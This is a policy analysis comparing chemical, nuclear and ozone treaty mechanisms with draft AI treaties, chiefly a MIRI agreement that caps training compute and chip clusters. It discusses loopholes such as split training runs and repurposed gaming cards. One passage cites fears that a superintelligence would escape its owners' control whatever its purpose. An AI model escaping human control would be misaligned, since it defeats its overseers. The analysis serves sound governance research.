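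Inspectors can't see intentions, and a government that wanted to cheat would declare peaceful ones. The chemical weapons treaty's exception for permitted purposes therefore applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent. If inspectors found five tonnes there, they could reject the explanation without knowing anyone's intentions. But a normal quantity doesn't prove that the declared purpose is the real one, since a water company with the usual amount of chlorine could still sell a few cylinders to a militia.

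The chemical weapons treaty sets numerical thresholds for production plants. If a chemical could serve as a weapon but has no lawful use above one tonne a year, a plant for making it counts as a chemical weapons production facility, unless the plant's capacity is below one tonne.

Article II defines a toxic chemical by its effect on living things, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". The schedules only list chemicals for particular checks, so the ban applies to a new poison as soon as it is made. The Novichok nerve agent used to poison Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 was a chemical weapon, even though the Novichok family was on none of the schedules at the time.

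### Chlorine and thiodiglycol

German troops released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the EUISS, an EU research institute. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with the same gas, and manufacturers need it to make PVC. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives chlorine as an example of a chemical that is on none of the treaty's schedules, is in very wide industrial use and has recently served as a weapon. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful, but the same cylinder, with its contents unchanged, becomes a chemical weapon when an air force sets it aside to drop on a town. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* counts any item with peaceful uses as a chemical weapon once someone intends to use it as one.

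Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but a single reaction turns it into mustard gas. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol. He denied knowing that Iraq wanted it for weapons, but a court in The Hague convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. The Harvard Sussex Program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention* cites the case as a sign that prosecutors can charge suppliers who know what their chemicals will be used for.

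*A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Crawford, Dugard, Heymann and colleagues, 1998) would make work on chemical or biological weapons an international crime for individuals. It repeats the CWC's purpose criterion almost word for word, but it would punish only people who act "knowingly" and would allow a defence for anyone who "reasonably believed" that their conduct wasn't prohibited. A purpose rule is harder to enforce against individuals than against governments, because a court has to establish what each person knew.

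### Where the criterion came from

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts considered how to control chemical weapons. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* quotes their report, which concluded that research into new gases "cannot be prohibited, restricted or supervised". Industry used several of the gases so much that nobody could restrict their manufacture, and most of the experts thought that even limits on quantity would be impractical. They proposed only a ban on gassing cities and other large groups of civilians. The diplomats overruled them and agreed a treaty banning any use of gas in war. It never took effect, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 contained a similar ban.

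The experts had been trying to regulate gases by name and amount, and had missed the option of regulating them by purpose. Technical committees of the League of Nations worked out this approach over several years. The full purpose criterion first appeared in the draft treaty for the disarmament conference of 1932–34. The conference failed, but states later adopted the criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

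People who argue that AI is too useful and too widespread for any treaty to control may be repeating a mistake made about chemicals in 1922. But the Chemical Weapons Convention took another seventy years, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows that a ban by purpose still needs enforcement. It bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes but provides no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it.

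### Aim inferred from scale

The MIRI agreement begins much as the CWC does. Article I bans the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by any means", which covers techniques nobody has invented yet. Article II defines ASI by ability, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Chemists can test a small sample of a compound for toxicity, but nobody can safely test an AI for that ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they chose computation as a proxy.

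Under Article II(2)(a), AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors can therefore show that a company broke the ban by showing how much computation it used and that it had no authorisation, without having to prove what it intended.

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and the CWC has had such disputes. In 2002 Russian special forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages. About 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. Russia called the operation law enforcement, a purpose the CWC permits. The CWC's members did not decide until 2021, in a divided vote, that law enforcement doesn't cover spraying people with such drugs.

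Criminal law also infers purpose from quantity. In Singapore, a court presumes that anyone caught with more than two grams of pure heroin meant to traffic it, but the accused can try to prove otherwise. Under the MIRI presumption, a company has no such chance and can avoid the presumption only by staying within the limits or getting permission. The presumption therefore covers an honest error in counting FLOP as well as a secret superintelligence project. Mistaking one for the other could have serious consequences, because Article XII allows attacks on AI facilities as a last resort.

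Scher and colleagues also suggest that states might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek to build ASI. The presumption applies only "for the purposes of this Agreement", but if a criminal court adopted it, prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a researcher acted deliberately. Crawford and colleagues' reasonable-belief defence would be worth adding.

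Article IV(4) softens the rule by letting the technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Exempted training may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China could block an exemption. In the earlier version, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, no single government could block one, because an exemption needs the votes of two-thirds of the Executive Council, or ten of its fifteen seats.

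Article VIII permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, which is the closest the agreement comes to a purpose exception. This permission covers only research that doesn't advance general abilities, and it doesn't raise the limit on training.

### A drug-discovery model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a pharmaceutical company wants to train a model that designs drug molecules, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a large but plausible amount. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, reported using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024, and that run would already have broken MIRI's limit. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, training the drug model would take ten years on sixteen H100s and about two months on a thousand, so the company would have to use a declared data centre.

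Under a rule modelled on the CWC, the training would be illegal unless the company could claim the exception for medical purposes. Inspectors would check whether the type of training fitted the claim. Training on protein structures and laboratory results on how molecules bind would fit it, but the company would have to explain a large share of web pages and computer code in the training data.

The quantity would be much harder to judge. Engineers can work out how much chlorine a city's waterworks needs, but nobody knows how much computation a drug model needs. A bigger model would often work better, so almost any amount of computation is consistent with the purpose. If the data looked right, the company would probably get its exception. It would lose the exception if it later used the model to design poisons.

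Under the MIRI agreement, the training is five times over the limit, and a medical purpose doesn't make it lawful. If the company goes ahead, it is presumed to be trying to build ASI, even if it trains the model only on data about molecules. Article VIII doesn't help, because the company has broken Article IV.

The company has some lawful options. It could seek an exemption for medical technology, which would require the Director-General to consider the project safe and neither the United States nor China to veto it. Even then, the training could use only techniques on an approved list. The company could instead cut the training to just under 10^24 FLOP, but its government would then have to report the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors would normally have to approve the work in writing. It could also adapt a model that predates the agreement, using no more than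 10^23 FLOP.

The same amount of computation can also train a general-purpose language model that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train one such model, gpt-oss-120B. The MIRI rule treats the two projects alike, which burdens the drug company. A purpose rule could distinguish between them only if inspectors could interpret the training data. Even then, OpenAI could truthfully say that its model is useful for drug research too.

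### Would a purpose rule suit AI?

A rule based on purpose would go out of date more slowly than a compute limit, because better algorithms get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would probably need updating if someone invented a kind of AI that needed fewer chips. A ban on AI intended for mass killing would apply to a model of any size, however its developer had trained it.

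The CWC reaches this far because it combines purpose with a physical property, toxicity. Without an equivalent property, an AI treaty would require checking the purpose of every spreadsheet and spellchecker. Evaluators can test a finished model for some dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and a treaty could require those tests before release. Testing at that stage might be soon enough for dangers that depend on people using the model. Scher and colleagues worry about systems that could be dangerous as soon as they exist, and a test after training may come too late for those.

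The criterion also protects civilian business. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) cites the CWC to argue that states can ban a weapon without holding back the peaceful technology behind it. The convention's preamble promotes free trade in chemicals. AI companies might accept inspectors more readily if a treaty gave them a right to continue their medical and industrial work. Under the MIRI agreement, large training runs for such work would depend on an exemption that either of two governments could veto.

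The strength of this argument depends on where the danger comes from. Apart from leaks, chlorine at a waterworks harms nobody until someone decides to use it as a weapon, so the CWC can allow peaceful uses with little loss of safety. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence would escape its owners' control whatever they had built it for, and that someone might make one by accident. If they are right, a system meant to cure cancer could be just as dangerous as one meant for war. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists using AI to design a virus has much more reason to want a ban based on purpose.

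*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) distinguishes between agreements that deny countries a technology and bans that leave the technology available but prohibit its use in weapons. The CWC is mostly the second kind. The MIRI agreement restricts the technology itself, as the NPT does, and a broad exception for peaceful purposes would undo much of that restriction. The companies that train the largest models say they want to cure diseases, and many of their staff surely mean it, so a test of intent would let nearly all of these companies keep training them.

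General models are also hard to ban by purpose because they have no single purpose. Chlorine doesn't have one either, so whether the CWC bans it depends on the purpose of each owner's stock. An AI treaty could likewise set rules for each customer's use of a model. But a tonne of chlorine used to treat drinking water can't also go into a shell. A hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same model at the same time without leaving less of it for each other, so inspectors have no stock to measure.

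A model's purpose can also change after training. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described what happened when they changed their drug-design software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The computation came nowhere near any of the limits in the AI drafts, which shows how little quantity can reveal about use. (Scher and colleagues' limits would have missed it too, though they are not designed to catch this kind of misuse.)

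The CWC covers a change of purpose because it bans keeping a chemical weapon as well as making one. A lawful stock becomes unlawful when its owner decides to use it for killing, and inspectors may notice that some drums are missing. With AI, inspectors would have to watch what the model was doing. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Many AI companies already screen their users for attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how many attempts they miss.

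Negotiators could combine the two approaches. Article IV(4) gives the Director-General no standard for deciding which activities are safe, and the CWC's second condition could supply one. An activity would then stay exempt only while its training data, techniques and amount of computation fitted its stated purpose. Article II could also allow a company to use its training records to rebut the presumption.

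The drug company would still need permission to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would know what it had to show. However, there would be more arguments about wording, which the numerical caps were supposed to prevent. Inspectors would also need enough expertise to recognise a general-purpose model described as a medical one.

### Autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons is easier to draft because it covers only weapons. Human Rights Watch's proposal applies to weapons systems that use sensors to select and attack targets. Drug-discovery software falls outside that definition, so the drafters don't need a list of permitted purposes.

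The proposal would ban weapons that "by their nature" operate without meaningful human control, and weapons that pick out people using data such as weight, heat or sound. Other systems that select and attack targets would stay lawful, but their users would have to keep meaningful control over them.

Although Human Rights Watch cites the CWC as a precedent, these prohibitions depend on how a weapon works rather than on what its owner intends. The Mine Ban Treaty is a closer model because it bans mines that a victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control, even if the explosive is the same. Similarly, the protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not those used in eye surgery.

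The proposal's general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force is the part most like the general purpose criterion. Human Rights Watch prefers to regulate conduct here so that drafters don't have to foresee every technology, much as the CWC's negotiators didn't have to foresee every poison.

Software would complicate even this narrower treaty. A drone that requires its operator to confirm each target might need only an update to attack without confirmation, and an inspector who examined the aircraft might not notice the change. It is also debatable whether an officer who approves a target every few seconds has meaningful control.

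Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control works best when a rule is simple, such as "no gas". Early limits on submarine warfare failed because navies found them too hard to follow. They think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states could restrict particular uses. They also find that a weapon's military value matters most in deciding whether states will give it up. States lost fairly little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas armies have much more to gain from autonomous drones. Human Rights Watch wanted states to agree to start treaty negotiations by the end of 2021, but states missed that date.

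## Can AI be controlled through a list of items?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons without listing them, but its inspectors work from lists because nobody could check the purpose of every chemical in every factory. Nuclear exporters and the members of the Montreal Protocol also use lists. Each treaty has its own way of deciding what goes on the list and how much of each item matters, and the AI drafts combine parts of all three.

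### How the older treaties make their lists

Article III(2) of the NPT restricts exports to non-nuclear states of nuclear material and of equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The clause, quoted on the Federation of American Scientists' page *Zangger Committee*, allows such exports for peaceful purposes if the material comes under safeguards. Scher and colleagues cite the clause as a precedent for restricting chip sales but leave out this condition, which makes the clause look like an outright ban.

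The NPT doesn't define "especially designed or prepared". Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what the phrase covered. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they agreed that decisions would be made by consensus and would not be legally binding. Each government declared that it would apply the agreed list through its own export laws. The list became known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers IAEA safeguards. The Zangger Committee now has 39 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

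The entries are very specific. The 2017 edition, in the IAEA's *Communication of 24 January 2017 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2017), lists graphite for reactors if it has less than five parts per million of boron equivalent, a measure of impurities that absorb neutrons, and is denser than 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. The shipment must also exceed one kilogram. The list covers a reactor's steam generators but not the heat exchangers in its emergency cooling system. An exporter can check most of this with instruments or paperwork. But graphite of this grade has other uses, so each government still has to decide whether a shipment is going to a reactor.

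The CWC's schedules sort chemicals roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare (UK government, 2016). Schedule 1 holds agents such as sarin that have little or no civilian use, and a member may keep no more than one tonne of them in total. Thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient that can be made into mustard gas, is in Schedule 2. Phosgene, a First World War gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics, is in Schedule 3.

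A plant that handles more than a certain amount of a listed chemical in a year must declare it, and a plant that handles a larger amount can also be inspected. The Schedule 2 declaration figures below come from the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The inspection figures come from FAS's copy of the convention's Verification Annex and from *Thresholds*, a page by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC).

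| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The quantity of BZ that opens a plant to inspection is therefore one twenty-thousandth of the quantity for phosgene. Inspectors can also visit large plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because those plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

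The Montreal Protocol's annexes list gases by name and give each an ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. The values in UNEP's *Annex A* include 1.0 for CFC-12, 0.6 for CFC-115 and 10.0 for halon-1301, once common in fire extinguishers. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, each member multiplies its annual production of each gas by this value and adds up the results for each group of gases.

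Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-115. Its total is 1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.6, or 1,300 weighted tonnes. If it has to halve this total, it can stop making CFC-115 and cut CFC-12 by 350 tonnes, or choose another mix that its industry finds cheaper. It can't cut CFCs to make room for more halons, because halons are in a separate group with their own limit.

### What the AI drafts list

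Most of the items in the MIRI agreement have a counterpart in one of these systems:

| Item | How the MIRI agreement identifies it | Nearest older method |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Designed mainly for AI, or repurposed for it | Trigger list |
| Chip-making equipment | Machines used to make, test or package AI chips | Trigger list |
| Covered chip clusters | Over 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory | Ozone weights, with a threshold like the CWC's |
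| Training runs | Monitored above 10^22 FLOP, banned above 10^24 | CWC quantities |
| AI Technique Whitelist | Methods allowed in training above 10^22 FLOP | None |

The MIRI agreement sets thresholds for AI training, much as the CWC does for chemicals. But the CWC sets lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals, while the MIRI agreement's limits are by default the same for all new models. An AI treaty could set lower thresholds for more dangerous kinds of training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did this by requiring companies to report training above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

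The CWC also counts quantities over a year. The trigger list does the same for some materials, so an exporter can't avoid safeguards by sending uranium in many small shipments. The MIRI agreement counts operations per training run and doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model are added together. A developer could train a model with slightly less than 10^22 FLOP, train it again with the same amount the next week, and claim that neither run needed approval. Counting all the operations ever used to train a model would close this gap.

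The Whitelist names the training methods allowed above 10^22 FLOP and forbids all others. This has no precedent in the three treaties, where the trigger list, for example, controls only the items it names. European food law similarly permits only listed additives. The approach suits software in one respect, because it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. Inspectors can also compare the training code with the list before a run starts.

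It is hard to decide what counts as one method. The agreement's definition includes model architectures, ways of selecting data and the algorithms that adjust the weights. Engineers change these all the time, often by altering a line or two of code. A chemist can tell whether a sample is thiodiglycol, but two competent engineers could disagree about whether a modified algorithm is still the listed one. The agreement lets the technical body approve some small changes in advance, so the real limits would depend on how much that body allowed.

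Much of the hardware list doesn't exist yet either. Seven bracketed notes in the agreement defer details to unwritten annexes. Four concern what the agreement covers, including the precise definition of an AI chip, a full list of chip-making equipment and the stages of production to monitor. The others concern procedures, such as how to destroy a chip. Scher and colleagues point out that the NPT also left the details of its inspections to later agreements.

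That is a fair comparison, but there was more time to write the NPT's list. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, and the IAEA circulated the first trigger list in September 1974. The MIRI agreement would give members 120 days to move their chip clusters, and they would need the definition of an AI chip before that period began. Negotiators would therefore have to write at least that annex along with the treaty.

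The 2023 Miotti draft has a looser definition and no annexes. It defines "advanced hardware" as powerful chips that "can be used" to build AI systems above 10^21 FLOP. A single NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming card, can perform about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second. At half that speed, it would reach 10^21 operations in about nine months. Miotti asks members to report only "large concentrations" of such hardware, but doesn't say how large.

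### The H100-equivalent and the ozone unit

The H100-equivalent measures chips against the H100, much as ozone-depleting potential measures gases against CFC-11. The formula comes from American export rules, which define a chip's "total processing performance" as the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. The older A100 performs 312 trillion and scores 4,992, so it counts as 0.32 of an H100.

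Because the MIRI limit adds up capacity, a company can't avoid it by buying slower chips, since enough of them still add up to sixteen H100-equivalents. A limit that judges each chip separately doesn't prevent this. In 2023 the United States restricted exports to China of chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more, and NVIDIA then designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with a score of 2,368.

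Both units are proxies. The Montreal Protocol counts the gas a country produces, even though gas sealed in a refrigerator does no harm. The ozone-depleting potentials are also estimates, and later scientific assessments put halon-1301 nearer 16 than the treaty's 10. But a kilogram of CFC-11 does about the same damage wherever it leaks, while a chip's usefulness depends on its memory, its software and the other chips it can exchange data with.

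Memory matters because a model has to fit on the chips that train it. Engineers often allow about sixteen bytes per weight during ordinary training, so the 1,280 gigabytes on sixteen H100s can hold a model of around 80 billion weights. Scher and colleagues argue that memory matters less than speed overall, but they include a memory limit to prevent illicit training spread across many small sites. In the usual method for such training, each site needs its own copy of the model, so limiting each site's memory limits the model's size.

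The 2025 book draft has no such limit. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II*, only speed determines whether a cluster counts. The difference is large for some chips, as NVIDIA's published specifications show:

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory (gigabytes) | Most allowed by speed | Most allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 141 | 16 | 9 |
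| A100 | 0.32 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 106 | 13 |
| RTX 4090 | 0.33 | 24 | 47 | 53 |

(The last two columns use the MIRI agreement's figures. The book draft rounds an H100 up to 990 trillion operations, which makes room for one more H20.)

Under the book draft, someone could keep more than a hundred H20s in a building without telling anyone. Together they would have about eight times the memory of sixteen H100s, and H20s are good at running finished models, for which memory often matters more than raw speed. The MIRI agreement, which limits memory, allows only thirteen. Most data-centre chips reach the memory limit first under that agreement, so "sixteen H100-equivalents" is a misleading description of what people may own.

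The Montreal Protocol also had to add a second unit. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have the same ozone-depleting potential, but CFC-12 traps more than twice as much heat over a century, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019). Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do almost no damage to the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. These would have had no weight on the ozone scale, so members weighted them by their effect on the climate when adding them to the protocol in 2016.

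### Sixteen H100s for a week or two years

The times behind the sixteen-chip limit come from a short calculation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of this, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips would then manage:

16 × 0.5 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

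Dividing 10^22 by this rate gives about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, which is two years.

These times depend on the number format. They would double in 16-bit arithmetic, to about fifteen days and four years. Some newer chips can do 4-bit arithmetic at twice their 8-bit speed, and the agreement counts each 4-bit operation in full. On the same assumptions, a cluster of such chips at the sixteen-H100 limit could reach 10^24 operations in about a year, if developers can train good models in that format.

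The agreement's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models is much easier to break. A legal, unmonitored set of sixteen H100 chips would exceed it in 73 days, and the weights of several powerful models are already free to download. Scher and colleagues suggest that the chip limit might have to fall to eight, but that would only extend the time to 146 days.

### Chips designed for something else

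"Especially designed or prepared" works reasonably well for a fuel-handling machine that has no use outside a reactor. The MIRI agreement similarly defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", but the term may also include hardware "not originally designed for AI uses" if someone can effectively repurpose it. This second test depends on what a buyer could do with the hardware, not on what the manufacturer intended, so it can cover nearly everything that the first test leaves out.

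Without the second test, the agreement would also cover gaming cards. AI researchers made some of their early breakthroughs on these cards, and today's models still contain circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI needs. An RTX 4090 counts as a third of an H100 under the agreement's measure, so a gaming café with 48 of them would exceed the limit and become a covered chip cluster. Its owner would have to declare it, accept inspectors, update a register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a card to another site.

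Scher and colleagues are inconsistent about how hard it is to tell chips apart. Their notes on definitions say that no "bright line" separates AI chips from others, and that they rely on a cluster's total capacity instead. Their notes on production say that AI chips are easy to distinguish from others made by the same processes, such as smartphone chips, because they have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits. That may be true of data-centre chips, but a gaming card has the specialised circuits without the high-bandwidth memory.

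Using total capacity can solve the problem for clusters, but not for trade. Under Article VI, the rules for selling a chip depend partly on whether it is an AI chip, and a single chip isn't a cluster. Chip-making equipment is even harder to classify, because the agreement defines it by use and the same lithography machine can print both AI chips and phone processors.

Nuclear exporters faced a similar problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programme had bought a lot of ordinary industrial equipment. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate group of exporting countries, adopted a second list for equipment with both nuclear and civilian uses. An AI treaty could also have two lists. The full duties could apply to data-centre chips, while shops that sold powerful gaming cards would only have to report unusually large orders, and a café using those cards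 would not need inspections.

### Definitions of AI from American law

None of the three older treaties defines AI, so the drafters had to look elsewhere. Scher and colleagues adapted their definition from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill US senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025. Miotti doesn't name a source for his definition, which has six parts. The first five match the definition in section 238 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 almost word for word. The sixth matches one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

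Congress wrote these definitions for other purposes. The 2019 act required the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI, and a broad definition helped because it left out fewer projects. A broad definition also suits a whistleblower law, because a narrow one would leave some people unprotected. In a treaty that restricts AI, a definition that broad also covers harmless software. Miotti's definition includes any "set of techniques" meant to approximate a cognitive task, which could describe a pocket chess computer. Scher and colleagues admit that theirs is "possibly too broad" and may need refining to exclude spellcheckers.

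Both drafts mainly use compute thresholds to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. The broad wording matters more where there is no threshold. Miotti's draft bans "human-level artificial intelligence" regardless of the amount of computation, and a court would have to interpret that term using a definition intended for Pentagon administrators.

### Model weights on an export list

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to put AI models themselves on a control list. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to export these weights to most countries. The rule exempted published weights and any unpublished model less powerful than the best published one, so the threshold would have risen whenever someone published a more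 powerful model.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it. Officials said the rule would burden American companies and offend the many countries it put in a second tier. As a result, nobody found out whether the entry for model weights would have worked.

The entry depended on how much computation had gone into training the model. A laboratory can measure the boron in a block of graphite, but it can't work out the training computation from a file of weights. Two files of the same size may come from training runs that differ by a factor of ten. A licensing office would have had to rely on the developer's records, which a smuggler could leave out. Measuring quantity doesn't help either, because one copy of a model is as useful as a thousand. The CWC's tonnages and the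 protocol's weighted totals are both based on the assumption that more of the item means more danger.

### Are chips still worth counting?

The case against relying on chips has become stronger in 2026, because the United States now allows sales of more powerful chips to China and China is learning to make its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes an American policy that lets Chinese companies buy NVIDIA's H200. Before that, the most powerful NVIDIA chip they could legally buy was the H20, which has about a sixth of the power. China now also has a domestic supplier in Huawei, though Huawei's chips still lag behind the H200 in software and in linking large clusters together.

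Some recent progress also comes from letting a trained model work longer on a problem, and that computation doesn't count toward a limit on training. Scher and colleagues accept that this kind of progress could be an early sign that AI will need less training computation, but in 2025 they thought their proposed agreement would still work if governments adopted it soon.

Their case for chips, also from 2025, is that chips are practical to count. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and probably only two or three factories run the TSMC process that makes most AI chips. Being able to count chips answers part of the 2026 objection. Export controls are meant to keep chips away from China, so selling it H200s defeats their purpose, but under the MIRI agreement China would be a member and would have to declare its H200s like every other member. A legal sale leaves an invoice, so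 inspectors could trace those chips more easily than smuggled ones. Huawei's factories would be a bigger problem, since inspectors would need access to a supply chain that other countries know less about.

The best argument for a hardware list is that the number of chips in a building limits how much training can happen there. Researchers are arguably easier to count than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. But nobody can tell from a researcher's address what she is working on.

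The argument is weaker for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find a site with 100,000 H100s easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. At the chip speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in twelve days, and 100 would in less than four months. Counting chips could therefore rule out a secret project on the scale of today's largest data centres, but catching a small one would depend on purchase records, whistleblowers and luck.

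## Who may change the lists and thresholds, and how fast?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) entered into force in 1997, but its members added no chemicals to the schedules until 2019. An AI treaty couldn't leave its thresholds unchanged for that long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The CWC and the Montreal Protocol both have quicker procedures for technical changes than for ordinary amendments. The later AI drafts allow even quicker changes, mainly because they let fewer people decide.

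### How Novichok agents got onto the list

Amending the main text of the CWC is very hard. Under Article XV, a third of the members must ask for a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, no member may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. A shorter procedure, without ratification, covers technical changes to the annexes and any change to the schedules, however important. It doesn't cover the rules on challenge inspections, although they are also in an annex.

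The Salisbury nerve agent attack of 4 March 2018 led to the first additions to the list since the treaty took effect, according to Chemistry World. That June, two people in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed it on her wrists and died nine days later (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020). The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. The dates below come from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

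| Step | Time allowed | Novichok proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Members send a proposal to the Director-General | | 16 October 2018 |
| Director-General evaluates it | 60 days | 14 December 2018 |
| Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receiving the proposal | 14 January 2019 |
| Any member may object | 90 days | A member objected |
| Conference of all members decides, if anyone objected | Next session | 27 November 2019 |
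| Director-General notifies members | | 10 December 2019 |
| Change takes effect | 180 days | 7 June 2020 |

Russia objected, and Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* reported that this forced the matter to the November conference. An objection can delay a technical change but not block it, because the conference can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus.

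The conference decided this case by consensus, without a vote. Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018, and an objection sent that to the conference too. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records consultations between Russia and the three sponsors, and in September 2019 Russia dropped one group of chemicals from its list. The conference then adopted both proposals, to "a spontaneous round of applause", according to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. Two days later the same delegates passed a budget by 106 votes to 19 over Russian and Chinese opposition, so the sponsors could probably have won a vote on Novichoks as well.

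The procedure took 600 days from proposal to entry into force. Without the objection it could have taken about 360, but the extra time secured Russia's agreement to a list that it has to apply in its own laboratories and factories.

The delay did little harm, because the convention's ban doesn't depend on the schedules. In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was illegal even though the entries didn't cover it. *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* explains that the new entries covered agents with one type of chemical branch (amidine), while the one used on Navalny apparently had another (guanidine).

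If an AI treaty's threshold became outdated, its other rules would offer less protection. The MIRI agreement bans developing superintelligence by any means. But a company that stayed under the limits would deny that it was doing so, and the presumption about its aims wouldn't apply, so in practice legality would depend on the number of operations.

### Adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol

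Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten controls on a listed gas much more easily than they can add a new one. Tightening controls is called an adjustment and is covered by Article 2(9). The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, and members must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. Six months after the UN circulates the decision, it binds every member without ratification, including those that voted against it.

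In 1987 members agreed only to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. An adjustment in 1990 required developed countries to phase them out completely by 2000, and another in 1992 moved that deadline to 1996. Members agreed to both adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of being outvoted may have encouraged them to agree.

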